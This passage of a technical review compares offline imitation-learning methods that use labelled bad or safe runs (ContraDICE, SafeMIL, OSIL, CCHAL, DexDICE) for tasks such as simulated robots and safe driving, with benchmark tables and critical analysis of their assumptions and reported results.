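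The two methods are therefore not equivalent for a network. In the experiments, Q-weighting learned better policies, while advantage-weighting often fluctuated and gave high weights to bad actions. Hoang and colleagues attribute this to errors in $V$, which affect only the advantage weights. Another plausible reason is that Q-weighting gives more weight to states with higher $V$. If 3% of a pool's steps come from experts and $V$ is $3.5\beta$ higher in the states they visit, Q-weighting raises the experts' share of the training weight to about half.

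That helps when most of the data is bad. It also means the network learns little about low-value states, such as the moments after a stumble or a missed turn, where it must learn to recover from its mistakes.

### Scores on the 18 datasets

Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on the 18 datasets from the cloning comparison, each with a single labelled expert run. They trained every method five times. The table gives average normalised scores, and the last three columns cover the methods that use the bad set. Adapted DWBC is a version of DWBC that they made for this comparison.

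| Pool | SMODICE | ILID | ReCOIL | ContraDICE, no bad set | SafeDICE | Adapted DWBC | ContraDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, random (4) | 43 | 69 | 42 | 90 | 15 | 17 | 100 |
| Walking, medium (4) | 47 | 64 | 65 | 80 | 60 | 12 | 99 |
| Hand, human and cloned (4) | 3 | 1 | 26 | 65 | 5 | 3 | 91 |
| Hand, human only (4) | 0 | 2 | 96 | 103 | 6 | 3 | 107 |
| Kitchen (2) | 4 | 20 | 50 | 33 | 2 | 13 | 51 |
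| **All 18** | **21.2** | **32.4** | **56.6** | **78.8** | **19.5** | **9.2** | **94.1** |

ContraDICE scored highest on 17 of the 18 datasets. ReCOIL beat it on one of the two kitchen datasets, 50.6 to 48.9. ContraDICE came close to the average expert score on the walking tasks (about 106) and the hand tasks (about 108), but not on the kitchen tasks (about 75).

The comparison with SafeDICE is uneven because SafeDICE isn't given the expert run. The adapted DWBC is also a weak baseline. It trains one classifier for good runs and one for bad, subtracts the second output from the first, and uses the difference in DWBC's formula in place of a probability. The formula divides by this number, which can be zero or negative. The adaptation's score of 9.2, about a third of what plain cloning of the pool achieved, is little evidence about whether weighted cloning in general can use bad runs.

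ReCOIL is the most important competing method, and its scores in this study are much lower than Sikchi and colleagues reported for similar pools. With 30 expert runs among random data, ReCOIL averaged 81 on the four walking robots in their study and 42 in this one. On the hand tasks with cloned data, it averaged 90 in their study and 26 in this one. SMODICE's scores on the random walking pools, though, are close in the two studies.

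The gap may exist because Sikchi and colleagues tuned ReCOIL for each environment, while Hoang and colleagues ran the released code. For ContraDICE, Hoang and colleagues list separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each dataset, with $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.8 and $\beta$ between 3 and 30. If ReCOIL's original scores are right, the two methods are about equal on the hand tasks with cloned data, and ContraDICE's lead on the random walking pools shrinks from 58 points to 19.

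### What the bad runs contributed

The cleaner comparison is between ContraDICE and the same method without the bad set. Adding the bad runs raised the average by 15.3 points, from 78.8 to 94.1. ContraDICE leads ReCOIL by 37.5 points in this study, so more than half of that lead does not come from the bad data.

The gain was largest when a simulated hand moved a ball with cloned data in the pool, where the score rose from 34.5 to 92.1. Hopper and HalfCheetah with medium data also gained a lot (70.6 to 103.7 and 48.6 to 77.6). The smallest gain was for opening a door with only human data, from 104.7 to 105.0, but an expert scores 105.3 there. Among the walking tasks, the bad set helped least on HalfCheetah with random data (84.4 to 86.7).

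Some of these differences are uncertain. On Hopper with random data, the score rose from 79.4 to 93.6, but the standard deviations were 33 and 20. The gains on the ball-moving task and on HalfCheetah with medium data are much larger than the variation.

Bad runs helped twice as much in the medium walking pools as in the random ones. A plausible reason is that one expert run is enough to tell an expert from a robot that flails at random. A half-trained robot walks somewhat like an expert, so examples of its gait help the classifiers find the difference. Among the hand tasks, the gain was 26 points where about 2% of the pool was good and 4 points where about 70% was good.

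In theory, it is surprising that the bad set helps at all. Dividing the mixture equation by $d_U$ gives

$$\frac{d_B}{d_U} = \frac{1 - \eta\, d_G/d_U}{1-\eta}.$$

If the good-to-pool ratio is exact, it determines the bad-to-pool ratio for any given share of good data in the pool. The score $\Psi$ then ranks the records in the same order with or without the bad set, and the repulsion weight only spreads their weights further apart. Any gain from adding the bad set may therefore come from correcting errors in a classifier trained on only one expert run, or from the sharper weights, which don't require any bad runs.

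A simple control would separate the two explanations: keep $\alpha$ fixed but replace the bad set with runs drawn at random from the pool. The second ratio would then be about 1 everywhere, leaving only the sharpening. Hoang and colleagues don't report this test, but they did vary the number of bad runs, and the method needed about ten to reach its best scores. Sharpening alone can't easily explain why ten runs work better than one, so the content of the bad runs probably matters too.

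The control would also be useful in practice, because in a mostly bad pool, runs drawn at random are nearly the same as runs labelled bad. Ten runs drawn blindly from the HalfCheetah pool with random data would include no expert run about 75% of the time.

### How many runs of each kind

ContraDICE still performed well with a single bad run. SafeDICE gained nothing from larger bad sets, and the adapted DWBC learned only on Hopper.

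In another test, Hoang and colleagues left out the bad set and increased the number of labelled expert runs from 1 to 25. Three to five were enough for near-expert scores on all the walking and hand tasks. Since one expert run with ten bad ones did about as well, they estimate that two to five bad runs help as much as one good run. Labelling bad trips instead of more good ones would therefore make sense for the driving company if bad trips are easy to identify. But the estimate comes from bad runs that perfectly match the bad part of the pool. A folder of accidents that contains only some kinds of bad driving would probably help less.

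With many expert runs, ILID sometimes outperformed the version of ContraDICE that doesn't use the bad set on the walking tasks. Hoang and colleagues explain that ContraDICE's last step clones the whole pool and can give high weights to poor records, while ILID discards records that don't lead to expert states. They suggest adding a similar filter to ContraDICE.

They also varied the number of expert runs hidden in the pool. ContraDICE reached near-expert scores on seven of the eight walking and hand tasks. ReCOIL, the best of the other methods, learned four and needed more hidden expert runs than ContraDICE.

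### Sensitivity to the settings

Hoang and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and found that it noticeably affects the scores, but that a broad range of values works well. The ideal solution is consistent with this, at least for tasks where one good action per state is enough. In the three-action example, every value from 0.4 upward gives nearly the same policy.

They also tried $\alpha \geq 1$, where the objective is no longer convex. To avoid dividing by $1-\alpha$, they replaced the weight $e^{\Psi/(1-\alpha)}$ with $e^{\Psi}$. The results were poor overall, but this weight gives a different method with a milder effect. Reweighting the three-action pool with $e^{\Psi}$ gives the first action a probability of 0.86 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.92 at $\alpha = 1.5$, both lower than the original formula gives at $\alpha = 0.4$. So we can't tell from this experiment whether stronger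 repulsion would help.

The temperature $\beta$ is the more delicate setting. Hoang and colleagues conclude that it needs little tuning, and for the medium walking pools that is fair, since every value from 10 to 30 gave a score of at least 76. The scores for the random pools tell a different story:

| Robot | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 15 | β = 20 | β = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 2 | 83 | 86 | 84 |
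| Ant | 61 | 116 | 118 | 115 | 116 |
| Hopper | 7 | 8 | 20 | 67 | 94 |
| Walker | 6 | 33 | 106 | 106 | 108 |

On HalfCheetah, the policy scores the same as plain cloning with a $\beta$ of 10 and nearly matches the expert with a $\beta$ of 15. Hopper needs a $\beta$ of 30. Low values fail here, whereas in the single-step example a small $\beta$ brought the policy closer to good behaviour. The cause is probably numerical, because the loss for $V$ contains $e^{(Q-V)/\beta}$, which becomes enormous when $\beta$ is small and the rewards are large. A practitioner with mostly bad data and no simulator could therefore pick a reasonable-looking value and get no benefit from the method. The results on these four robots suggest that 30 is the safest starting value.

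### When the labels are wrong

Besides the limit on $\alpha$, the other main limitation Hoang and colleagues name is that the method assumes correctly labelled runs. The ideal solution is fairly tolerant of some labelling errors. If a tenth of the bad set is really good behaviour, the first action's probability in the three-action example falls only from 0.99 to 0.93 at $\alpha = 0.5$.

If a tenth of the good set is actually bad behaviour, the bad set helps correct the error. Imitating that good set alone would give the third action a probability of 7%, and adding repulsion at $\alpha = 0.5$ would lower it to 0.03%. Repulsion doesn't help if the good set is a single run, as it was in the main experiments, and that run is mislabelled.

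A label can also be correct for a run but wrong for most of its steps. If ten car trips of 1,000 steps each were labeled bad because every trip included one red-light violation, the second classifier would get about ten useful records out of 10,000. The other 9,990 would be ordinary driving labeled bad. The 18 datasets don't test this, because none of them contains runs that do the task well but break a safety rule.

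## Finding the bad step in a failed attempt

When a single violation gives a whole driving trip a bad label, an objective that makes every action in the trip less probable mostly suppresses sensible driving. Good trips that cover the same states offset much of this effect, although a difference of divergences still suppresses actions common to good and bad trips. The problem is worse in states where only bad trips provide labelled data. For example, if the only good trip goes through town and all ten bad trips include a stretch of motorway, the objective makes staying in lane on the motorway less probable and no good data offsets this.

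Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, similarly objects to pushing the policy away from every step of a failed run equally. Such a run often follows a sound strategy until one local departure spoils it, so this also pushes the policy away from the sound steps.

*CARF* (2026), a paper on training robots with failed attempts, warns that it can be misleading to keep the parts of a failed run that resemble successful runs and train the policy to avoid the rest. Part of a near-success may look very much like a success and still contain the critical fault. For example, a car about to run a red light looks much like one about to stop.

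### From a label on a run to a cost for each step

Multiple-instance learning trains a classifier from labels on groups of items instead of single items. Each group, called a bag, contains several instances whose own labels, 0 or 1, are hidden. The bag's label is 1 if at least one instance is labeled 1, and 0 otherwise. The natural application here would be to treat a trip as a bag and its steps as instances, so that a trip is bad if any step breaks a rule.

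In SafeMIL, the method of Burnwal and colleagues, each bag $\mathcal B$ holds $K$ whole trajectories or $K$ short fragments, drawn from either the bad set or the pool. A bag from the pool counts as positive if it contains at least one good trajectory. With whole trajectories, this has probability $1-(1-\eta)^K$, which is 99.9% when 5% of the pool's trajectories are good and $K = 128$, as in the experiments.

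A network $\hat c(s,a)$ gives each step a cost between 0 and 1, and a bag's score is the average total cost of its runs:

$$S(\mathcal B) = \frac1K\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal B}\sum_t \gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t).$$

Training then applies the usual preference model to pairs of bags, so that the bad bag $\mathcal B_B$ should score higher than the pool bag $\mathcal B_U$:

$$\min_{\hat c}\; -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{S(\mathcal B_B)}}{e^{S(\mathcal B_B)}+e^{S(\mathcal B_U)}}\right].$$

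No label says which step was risky, but we can see how a cost per step emerges by looking at a single state-action pair. Each time it occurs in the bad bag, training raises its cost, and each time it occurs in the pool bag, training lowers it by the same amount. For large bags, the average push is therefore proportional to

$$d_B(s,a) - d_U(s,a) = \eta\,\big(d_B(s,a) - d_G(s,a)\big).$$

In the three-action example with 5% good data, the push is −0.03 for the first action, zero for the second and +0.03 for the third. Ordinary driving that good and bad runs share gets no push, unlike under uniform repulsion. But the factor $\eta$ weakens the useful signal when most of the pool is bad, and noise can hide it.

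Burnwal and colleagues prove that, with the same 99.9% probability, the bad bag has a higher cost than the pool bag, assuming all bad runs have similar costs. Suppose instead that bad runs have an average cost of 200 with a standard deviation of 100, and good runs have a cost of 10. The bad bag then has the higher cost only about 77% of the time, because the few good runs among the pool bag's 128 barely lower its average.

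SafeMIL uses fragments of five or ten steps to save computation, but fragments this short can easily miss a brief violation. If a bad trip has one violation in 1,000 steps, a random five-step fragment contains it about 0.5% of the time, so slightly more than half of the "bad" bags contain no violation. The comparison can still work on average, but it needs far more examples than it would for a fault that lasts most of the trip.

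### What SafeMIL does with the costs

After estimating a cost for each step, SafeMIL adds the costs up again and clones the pool with one weight per run:

$$w(\tau) = \exp\!\left(-\frac1\beta\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)\right), \qquad \beta = 0.5.$$

A violation therefore lowers the weight of every other action in its run. The policy learns less from the sensible driving in that run, but it isn't trained to avoid it. The discount causes an odder problem, which is that late violations barely count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 500 counts for only 0.0066, so as the formula is written, a run with one violation that late keeps almost 99% of its weight.

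Burnwal and colleagues also tried weighting each step separately by $1-\hat c(s,a)$, which avoids both problems. On the two tasks they tested, it did about as well as weighting whole runs.

The main experiments cover six tasks from the DSRL benchmark, with 50 labelled bad runs and 200 unlabelled runs for each. In three tasks, a simulated robot must stay under a speed limit, and in the other three, a small robot must move around while avoiding hazards. Zero in the table is the cost of the reference policy, COptiDICE, so a negative number means a lower cost. "Preferences" is a method that learns a reward from comparisons of single fragments.

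| Task | Mean cost of bad runs | Cloning the pool | Best other method | SafeMIL | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 325 | 14.7 | 6.9 (SafeDICE) | 1.2 | 5.54 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 167 | 89.8 | 60.4 (preferences) | 10.2 | 5.97 |
| Ant, speed limit | 221 | 38.5 | 25.7 (preferences) | 0.9 | 29.88 |
| Point-Circle2 | 255 | 83.4 | 4.8 (preferences) | 39.2 | 0.12 |
| Point-Goal1 | 88 | 10.3 | 10.3 (cloning) | 5.6 | 1.86 |
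| Point-Button1 | 174 | −10.7 | −15.4 (adapted DWBC) | −10.3 | 0.51 |

Burnwal and colleagues summarise these results as a median performance 3.7 times better than the best baseline. That figure is halfway between 1.86 and 5.54, the middle two of the six ratios in the last column. The ratios use each method's cost minus the reference policy's cost, not its full cost. If the reference policy's cost on Ant were 20, for instance, the full costs would be about 46 and 21, a ratio of 2.2 instead of almost 30. On Point-Button1 every method had a lower cost than the reference, so the ratio has no clear meaning there.

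SafeMIL's safety advantage varied by task, so the separate results are more informative. It was much safer than the alternatives under speed limits and somewhat safer on Point-Goal1, and its return was never more than about 14% below the clone's. It was no safer than the clone on Point-Button1, and the preference method did far better than SafeMIL on Point-Circle2. UNIQ also did far better under speed limits than around hazards.

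Larger bags lowered the cost on Swimmer up to a point but made little difference on Point-Goal1. On Swimmer, single-step fragments worked about as well as ten-step ones, so SafeMIL doesn't seem to rely on the order of events. The bad runs had high costs, meaning most contained dozens of violations, so none of these tasks tests whether SafeMIL can find one fault in a long run.

### Copying a competent pool under a cost limit

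The same three researchers take a different approach in *OSIL*. From a pool of high-return runs with varying costs, it tries to learn the policy with the best return within a cost limit $b$:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim p_0}\big[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big]\le b,$$

where $Q_c(s,a)$ is the total discounted cost to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on.

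Without rewards, the learner can't compute $J$. *OSIL* replaces it with the lower bound described earlier, which guarantees that a policy close to the pool's can't earn much less. The proof compares the two policies step by step. In any state, their actions can be sampled jointly so that they differ with probability equal to the total variation distance between the policies. A different action changes the expected return by at most $2\epsilon$. Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance by the square root of the KL divergence, and adding up the discounted steps gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

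Maximising this bound means minimising the largest KL divergence in any state, which is impractical, so *OSIL* minimises the average over the pool's states instead. This average is the cloning loss. The guarantee no longer holds strictly, because the average can be low even when the divergence is large in rarely visited states. *OSIL* argues that the policy is unlikely to reach such states. This argument is weaker if most drivers in the pool are careless, because a policy that avoids their violations has to visit states that few of them reached.

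The costs come from a network trained much like SafeMIL's, with one fragment in each bag. A second loss trains the network to represent the five steps of a fragment with similar vectors. This lets neighbouring steps share information, but presumably also makes it harder to tell which step was bad. Removing this loss led to policies with higher costs on every task except Swimmer.

*OSIL* then learns $Q_c(s,a)$ by fitting it to $\hat c(s,a) + \gamma\, Q_c(s',\pi(s'))$, which passes blame backward in time. If running the light has a cost of 1, accelerating toward it three steps earlier has a cost of about 0.97, provided that one leads to the other. SafeMIL has nothing like this. Finally, the policy minimises

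$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{d_U}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big].$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises when the policy's actions have a higher estimated cost than the recorded ones and falls when they have a lower one. A difference of 1 in cost changes $\lambda$ by a factor of about 2.7. The rule doesn't include the limit $b$, so a user can't cap violations at, say, ten per run. They can only tune the base value of $\lambda$, and *OSIL* reports that the results are sensitive to that value.

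### Which pools defeat which methods

According to *OSIL*, SafeDICE works if the pool contains only low-cost and high-cost runs, and preference learning works if the pool is entirely low-cost. Both fail when the pool includes runs of intermediate cost. SafeDICE subtracts only the behaviour found in the bad set, so intermediate-cost runs, which are missing from that set, stay in the target.

The experiments used the same six tasks, with pools containing every run that earned more than half the maximum reward. SafeDICE performed about as well as plain cloning on most tasks, as *OSIL* predicted. But preference learning did better than SafeDICE, even though these pools violate its assumption more badly. *OSIL* didn't vary the mix of low, intermediate and high costs on its own, so its explanation of why each method fails is plausible but largely untested.

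*OSIL* did nearly 2.8 times better than the best alternative, averaged over the six tasks. This is again measured from the cost of a reference policy, and the comparison doesn't include SafeMIL. On Point-Circle2, *OSIL* still beat the alternatives with only five labelled bad runs, and also when a fifth of the bad labels were wrong.

A more direct test replaced the learned costs with the true ones. On the tasks with speed limits, this made almost no difference. On Point-Circle2 the true costs gave better results, while on Point-Goal1 and Point-Button1 the learned costs kept violations low but reduced the return. The learned total cost of a run tracked its true total well on Walker, Ant and Point-Circle2, and partly on the other three. But a correct total doesn't show that the network assigned the cost to the right steps.

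The methods failed most clearly when the bad set contained incompetent runs as well as dangerous ones. None learned a safe policy on either of the two tasks tested. *OSIL* explains that a robot can earn a low reward by standing still, circling or heading the wrong way, and a small bad set can't cover all of these behaviours as well as the dangerous ones.

### Where a failed run leaves a known strategy

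Islam's CHALIDE tries to repel the policy only near the point where a run went wrong. It groups stretches of behaviour into recognised strategies, uses a statistic based on these groups to measure where a failed run departs from them, and concentrates the repulsion there. It also requires the learned rewards to rank the strategies consistently.

Strategy groups can reveal where a driver departs from their usual behavior. Suppose careful drivers brake at an amber light with probability 0.9, hurried drivers brake with probability 0.3, and both are equally common. If a driver brakes at three amber lights, the probability that the driver is careful rises from 50% to 96%. If the same driver accelerates at the fourth, it falls to 79%, and this drop marks the step to examine. The related methods in Islam's dissertation assign stretches to strategies using a similar product of action probabilities,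 adjusted for how typical the states are.

This would work well for a good driver who makes one mistake. It would work less well for a driver who follows a recognisable but dangerous strategy from the start, because that driver never departs from it. An unusual manoeuvre that avoids an accident might also look like a fault.

Islam's experiments on learning from failed runs use CCHAL, a method related to CHALIDE, so they support CHALIDE's idea only indirectly. CCHAL multiplies two scores for each step. The first spreads a run's overall quality across its steps, giving similar values to similar situations and actions. The second measures how differently successful and failed runs behave in nearly the same state.

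For the second score, CCHAL finds the 15 most similar states in successful runs and the 15 most similar in failed ones. It compares the two sets of actions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. Dividing by $\log 2$ puts the score between 0 and 1. Suppose the action was to stop at a light in 14 of the 15 states from successful runs and in only one of the 15 from failed runs. After adding one to each count to avoid zeros, the score is 0.48. On an open road where everyone keeps to the lane, the score is close to zero.

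CCHAL learns a reward by comparing failed runs with successful ones, but its policies learn to imitate only the successful runs.

Islam tested CCHAL on hospital records of patients at risk of septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and on records of students using a tutoring program. The table gives Jaccard scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and recorded actions. THEMES is an earlier method that doesn't score individual steps.

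| Data | THEMES | CCHAL | CCHAL without the second score | CCHAL without failed runs in reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | 0.744 | 0.794 | 0.545 | 0.540 |
| Christiana Care | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| Intensive-care patients (MIMIC-III) | 0.883 | 0.890 | 0.769 | 0.776 |
| Tutoring program | 0.617 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.623 |

CCHAL did best on all four datasets. On the hospital data, removing either of its parts lowers performance by about the same amount and makes it worse than THEMES. This is strange because if each part made its own contribution, removing one should leave some of the gain. Islam suggests that the parts matter less in the tutoring data because each student made only ten decisions.

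These scores also measure agreement with recorded decisions, not patient outcomes. In one case, CCHAL recommended treatment seven hours before the clinician began it, but it is unknown whether earlier treatment would have helped the patient.

### Keeping crashes out of the imitation step

*Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot to reach a target without a map and without hitting anything. The paper uses IQL, an offline reinforcement learning method that ends with advantage-weighted cloning. The value functions learn from both successes and collisions, but the policy clones only successes.

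Advantage weights only compare actions within the same state, so they can fail to discount the actions that led to a crash. Just before a collision, a robot may be in a state that only failed runs reached. The recorded actions there all look equally poor, so their advantages are near zero and each gets a weight of about 1. A policy that clones the mixed data with these weights can therefore learn to drive into the wall.

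Wang and colleagues trained on 200,000 simulated samples, 90% from successful runs and 10% from collisions. They then tested each policy in three simulated rooms.

| Training | Success | Collisions | Collisions in the hardest room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning successes | 82.2% | 13.1% | 30.7% |
| IQL, successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% | 27.4% |
| IQL, everything mixed | 80.8% | 14.8% | 32.4% |
| IQL, collisions for values only | 85.3% | 10.9% | 25.3% |

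Mixing in the collisions was worse than leaving them out. Separating them worked best, but it beat using successes alone by only 1.4 percentage points, about the size of the variation between trials. The separated version drew 1.5% of each value-training batch from collisions, or about four samples in 256, while the mixed version presumably used the full 10%. Some of the gap between the two versions may come from using fewer collisions rather than from separating them. On real robots, the separated version completed courses on which the others crashed or got stuck, but Wang and colleagues give no success rates for these runs.

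*How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) also warns that adding failures can destabilise imitation, because successful and failed runs follow different action distributions. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), which trains software agents to use tools, shows that a failed action can still be useful as context. It leaves the failed action and its error message in the history so that the agent can learn from the recovery that follows, but it doesn't train the agent to copy the failed action. The method needs the error message to identify the bad step, and driving logs usually lack one.

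### What counts as a fault

The methods disagree about what makes a step faulty:

| Method | A step is suspect if | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMIL | it is more common in bad runs than in the pool | one brief violation in a long run |
| *OSIL* | it tends to lead to steps of that kind | danger that the bad set doesn't cover |
| CHALIDE | it departs from a recognised strategy | a strategy that was bad from the start |
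| CCHAL | successful and failed runs act differently in similar states | a state that no successful run reached |
| Wang and colleagues | it leads toward a recorded collision | harm that the reward doesn't measure |

Suppose a driver looks at a phone, brakes too late and enters the junction on red. SafeMIL would mainly flag the moment in the junction, because it distinguishes the bad runs most clearly. OSIL and the navigation method could trace the failure back to the late braking. CHALIDE and CCHAL could identify the late braking directly if they had enough examples of careful drivers at the same distance from the light. None of these methods could identify the phone as the cause unless the recorded state included it.

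The bad step is easier to find when a method has more than a fixed set of recordings to work with. *DISEIL* (2026) looks for the first step at which a robot policy's loss stays high for several steps in a row, then restores that situation and asks an expert to continue from there. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) trains agents by trial and error and estimates the probability that each step made progress. These estimates could separate useful steps from useless ones even when all eight attempts at a household task had failed. Opening the fridge and picking up the potato scored high, while attempts that did nothing scored close to zero.

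Some failed attempts contain no bad step. For example, a set of accident records may include both the trip of a driver who ran a red light and the trip of the driver they hit. The second driver's actions are just as common in good trips as in accidents. Comparing those frequencies across thousands of accidents would largely show that these actions weren't to blame, but ten accidents might be too few.

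## Staying inside safe behaviour

A learner given examples of unsafe runs has to work out which steps made them unsafe. Seo and colleagues' DexDICE avoids this problem by using no labelled bad runs. It learns from ten safe runs that may be slow, ten fast runs that may be unsafe, and a large unlabelled pool. The policy imitates the fast runs, but it may only use state-action pairs that also occur in safe behaviour.

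The driving company could therefore ask a careful driver for ten trips and a hurried driver for ten more. Neither driver has to produce a trip that is both safe and fast, which Seo and colleagues argue is hard to get from a single expert.

### Staying close and staying inside

Suppose a car on a clear road can crawl, drive at the speed limit or speed. Write $d_F$ for the fast runs' distribution and $d_S$ for that of the safe runs. The obvious way to combine them is to add a penalty for departing from the safe runs:

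$$\min_d\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_F) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_S).$$

The best policy is then a geometric average of the two distributions, as in DemoDICE. The last column instead keeps the fast drivers' proportions but removes speeding.

| Action | Fast runs | Safe runs | Penalty, α = 0.1 | Penalty, α = 1 | Penalty, α = 10 | Confinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 0.01 | 0.899 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.025 |
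| Drive at the limit | 0.39 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.975 |
| Speed | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.003 | 0 |

With a weak penalty, the policy speeds almost half the time. A penalty strong enough to stop the speeding makes it crawl.

If safe drivers never sped and the learner knew this exactly, even the weakest penalty would rule out speeding, because the divergence would be infinite. But real data and trained classifiers rarely give a probability of exactly zero. Confining the policy to the safe runs' support therefore needs a cut-off, because the strict definition of support includes speeding even if it makes up only a thousandth of those runs.

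The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) point out that a policy forced to stay close to nearly random data will act randomly, even if the data is good enough to learn a strong policy. They instead allow any action whose probability in the data is above a small threshold. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise leaves the policy free to choose among supported actions. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes the resulting policy as not skewed by the action probabilities in the data.

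A single penalty weight also has to suit every state. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) observe in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* that nearly all drivers stop at red lights but merge onto motorways in very different ways, many of them bad. In a maze with the same pattern, two standard methods with divergence penalties got stuck in the wide rooms, where the recorded actions varied most. With weaker penalties, they hit the walls of the narrow corridors. An approximate support constraint succeeded 80% of the time.

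However, Singh and colleagues acknowledge that divergence penalties had done better than support constraints on the D4RL tasks, where the behaviour varies more evenly across states.

These methods restrict the policy to actions that appear in the dataset, whether safe or not, mainly because predictions about other actions are unreliable. DexDICE restricts it further, to actions from the safe runs.

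### The objective

DexDICE solves

$$\min_d\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_F) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{supp}(d)\subseteq\operatorname{supp}(d_S)$$

and the flow constraint. Let $\mathbb{1}_S(s,a)$ be 1 for pairs in the safe support and 0 for all others. The support constraint then becomes $\sum_{s,a}\mathbb{1}_S(s,a)\,d(s,a)=1$, which means that all the policy's visits go to safe pairs. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for this equation and the usual $\nu(s)$ for the flow constraint, the derivation follows DemoDICE and gives the weights

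$$w(s,a)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\log\frac{d_F(s,a)}{d_U(s,a)}+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}_S(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s)\right).$$

Safe pairs get an extra factor of $e^\lambda$. Training raises $\lambda$ as long as some weight lies outside the safe support. In the example, $\lambda=5$ multiplies the weight of the two safe actions by 148, which cuts speeding from 60% to 1%. At $\lambda=10$, speeding falls below 0.01%.

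The multipliers $\nu$ can also steer the policy away from dead ends. An action may be common among safe drivers but lead to a state where the fast runs contain only unsafe continuations. Such a state gets a low $\nu$, which lowers the weight of the action that led there.

The final step is weighted cloning of the pool.

### Deciding which pairs count as safe

To estimate the safe support, DexDICE trains a classifier on the safe runs and the pool and reads off the ratio $d_S/d_U$. With $\eta$ as the safe share and $d_N$ as unsafe behaviour, the mixture equation gives

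$$\frac{d_N}{d_S}=\frac{1}{1-\eta}\,\frac{d_U}{d_S}-\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

A higher safe-to-pool ratio means a lower unsafe-to-safe ratio for any $\eta$, so DexDICE can rank the pairs without knowing $\eta$. It uses the safe runs to set its cut-off, rejecting roughly the fraction $\kappa$ of safe records with the lowest safe-to-pool ratios. Seo and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.01 for all the main benchmark tests.

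If half the pool comes from the safe drivers in the example and half from the fast ones, the ratios for crawling, driving at the limit and speeding are about 2.0, 0.41 and 0.003. If only a tenth comes from safe drivers, the ratios are about 9.1, 0.28 and 0.002. The three actions stay in the same order, and the cut-off moves with the ratios. With $\kappa=0.01$, it rejects speeding and accepts driving at the limit in both cases.

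A larger $\kappa$ makes the cut-off stricter but can remove useful behaviour. Only 10% of the safe records show driving at the limit, so a cut-off of $\kappa=0.2$ would reject it too, and the policy could only crawl.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Seo and colleagues prove that an ideal policy, one that never leaves the estimated support, makes no unsafe visits at all with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof requires the following:

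1. Every pair in the safe demonstrators' behaviour really is safe.
2. The policy visits only pairs that the pool contains, and visits none of them more than a fixed multiple as often as the pool does.
3. With probability at least $1-\delta/2$, the classifier's output is within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal output for every pair.
4. The ideal output is at least $\mu$ for every safe pair above a minimum frequency, and $\mu>2\varepsilon$.
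5. The $n_S$ safe records are independent, and $\kappa>\kappa_0+\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n_S)}$, where $\kappa_0$ is the share of safe behaviour with an ideal output of $\mu$ or less.

An ideal classifier outputs 0 for every unsafe pair, so the trained one outputs at most $\varepsilon$. The last two conditions put the cut-off above $\varepsilon$, so the trained classifier rejects every unsafe pair.

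The benchmark experiments don't meet these conditions. Ten runs of 1,000 steps give 10,000 safe records. At 95% confidence, the square root is 0.0136, which is already more than the $\kappa$ of 0.01. Successive steps also aren't independent.

The first condition fails too. The benchmark's runs come from policies that Liu and colleagues trained under a range of cost limits. Seo and colleagues call a run safe if its total cost is below 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task. If each violation costs 1, a 1,000-step run with 30 violations can count as safe. In that run, 3% of the records are unsafe, so a cut-off that removes 1% cannot remove them all.

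A support constraint doesn't limit how often the policy uses a permitted state-action pair. If a violation gets through the cut-off, the policy may commit it far more often than the safe drivers did. The same applies to manoeuvres that carry a small risk each time, such as overtaking on a country road. Careful drivers may do this once a year, but a policy under the constraint could do it at every opportunity.

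### A policy that can take any action

The trained policy wouldn't stay inside the support even if the support estimate were perfect, because weighted cloning produces a Gaussian policy. Such a policy spreads its probability in a bell curve around a preferred action, so it gives some probability to every action. In a test on six tasks, 14.9% of the policy's steps were outside the estimated support.

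Seo and colleagues therefore tried correcting each action just before the policy takes it. The correction adjusts the action to raise the safety classifier's output, until the action passes the cut-off or the search runs out of attempts. This reduced the steps outside the support to 0.9%. The average return fell slightly, from 0.65 to 0.62, and the average cost fell from 0.45 to 0.36 of the limit. Some states may have no acceptable action, so the correction can't eliminate steps outside the support completely.

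Leaving the estimated support isn't the same as being unsafe. On HalfCheetah, the correction reduced the share of steps outside the support from 38% to 0.07%, but the cost barely changed (0.26 to 0.25). On Hopper, the cost fell by more than half.

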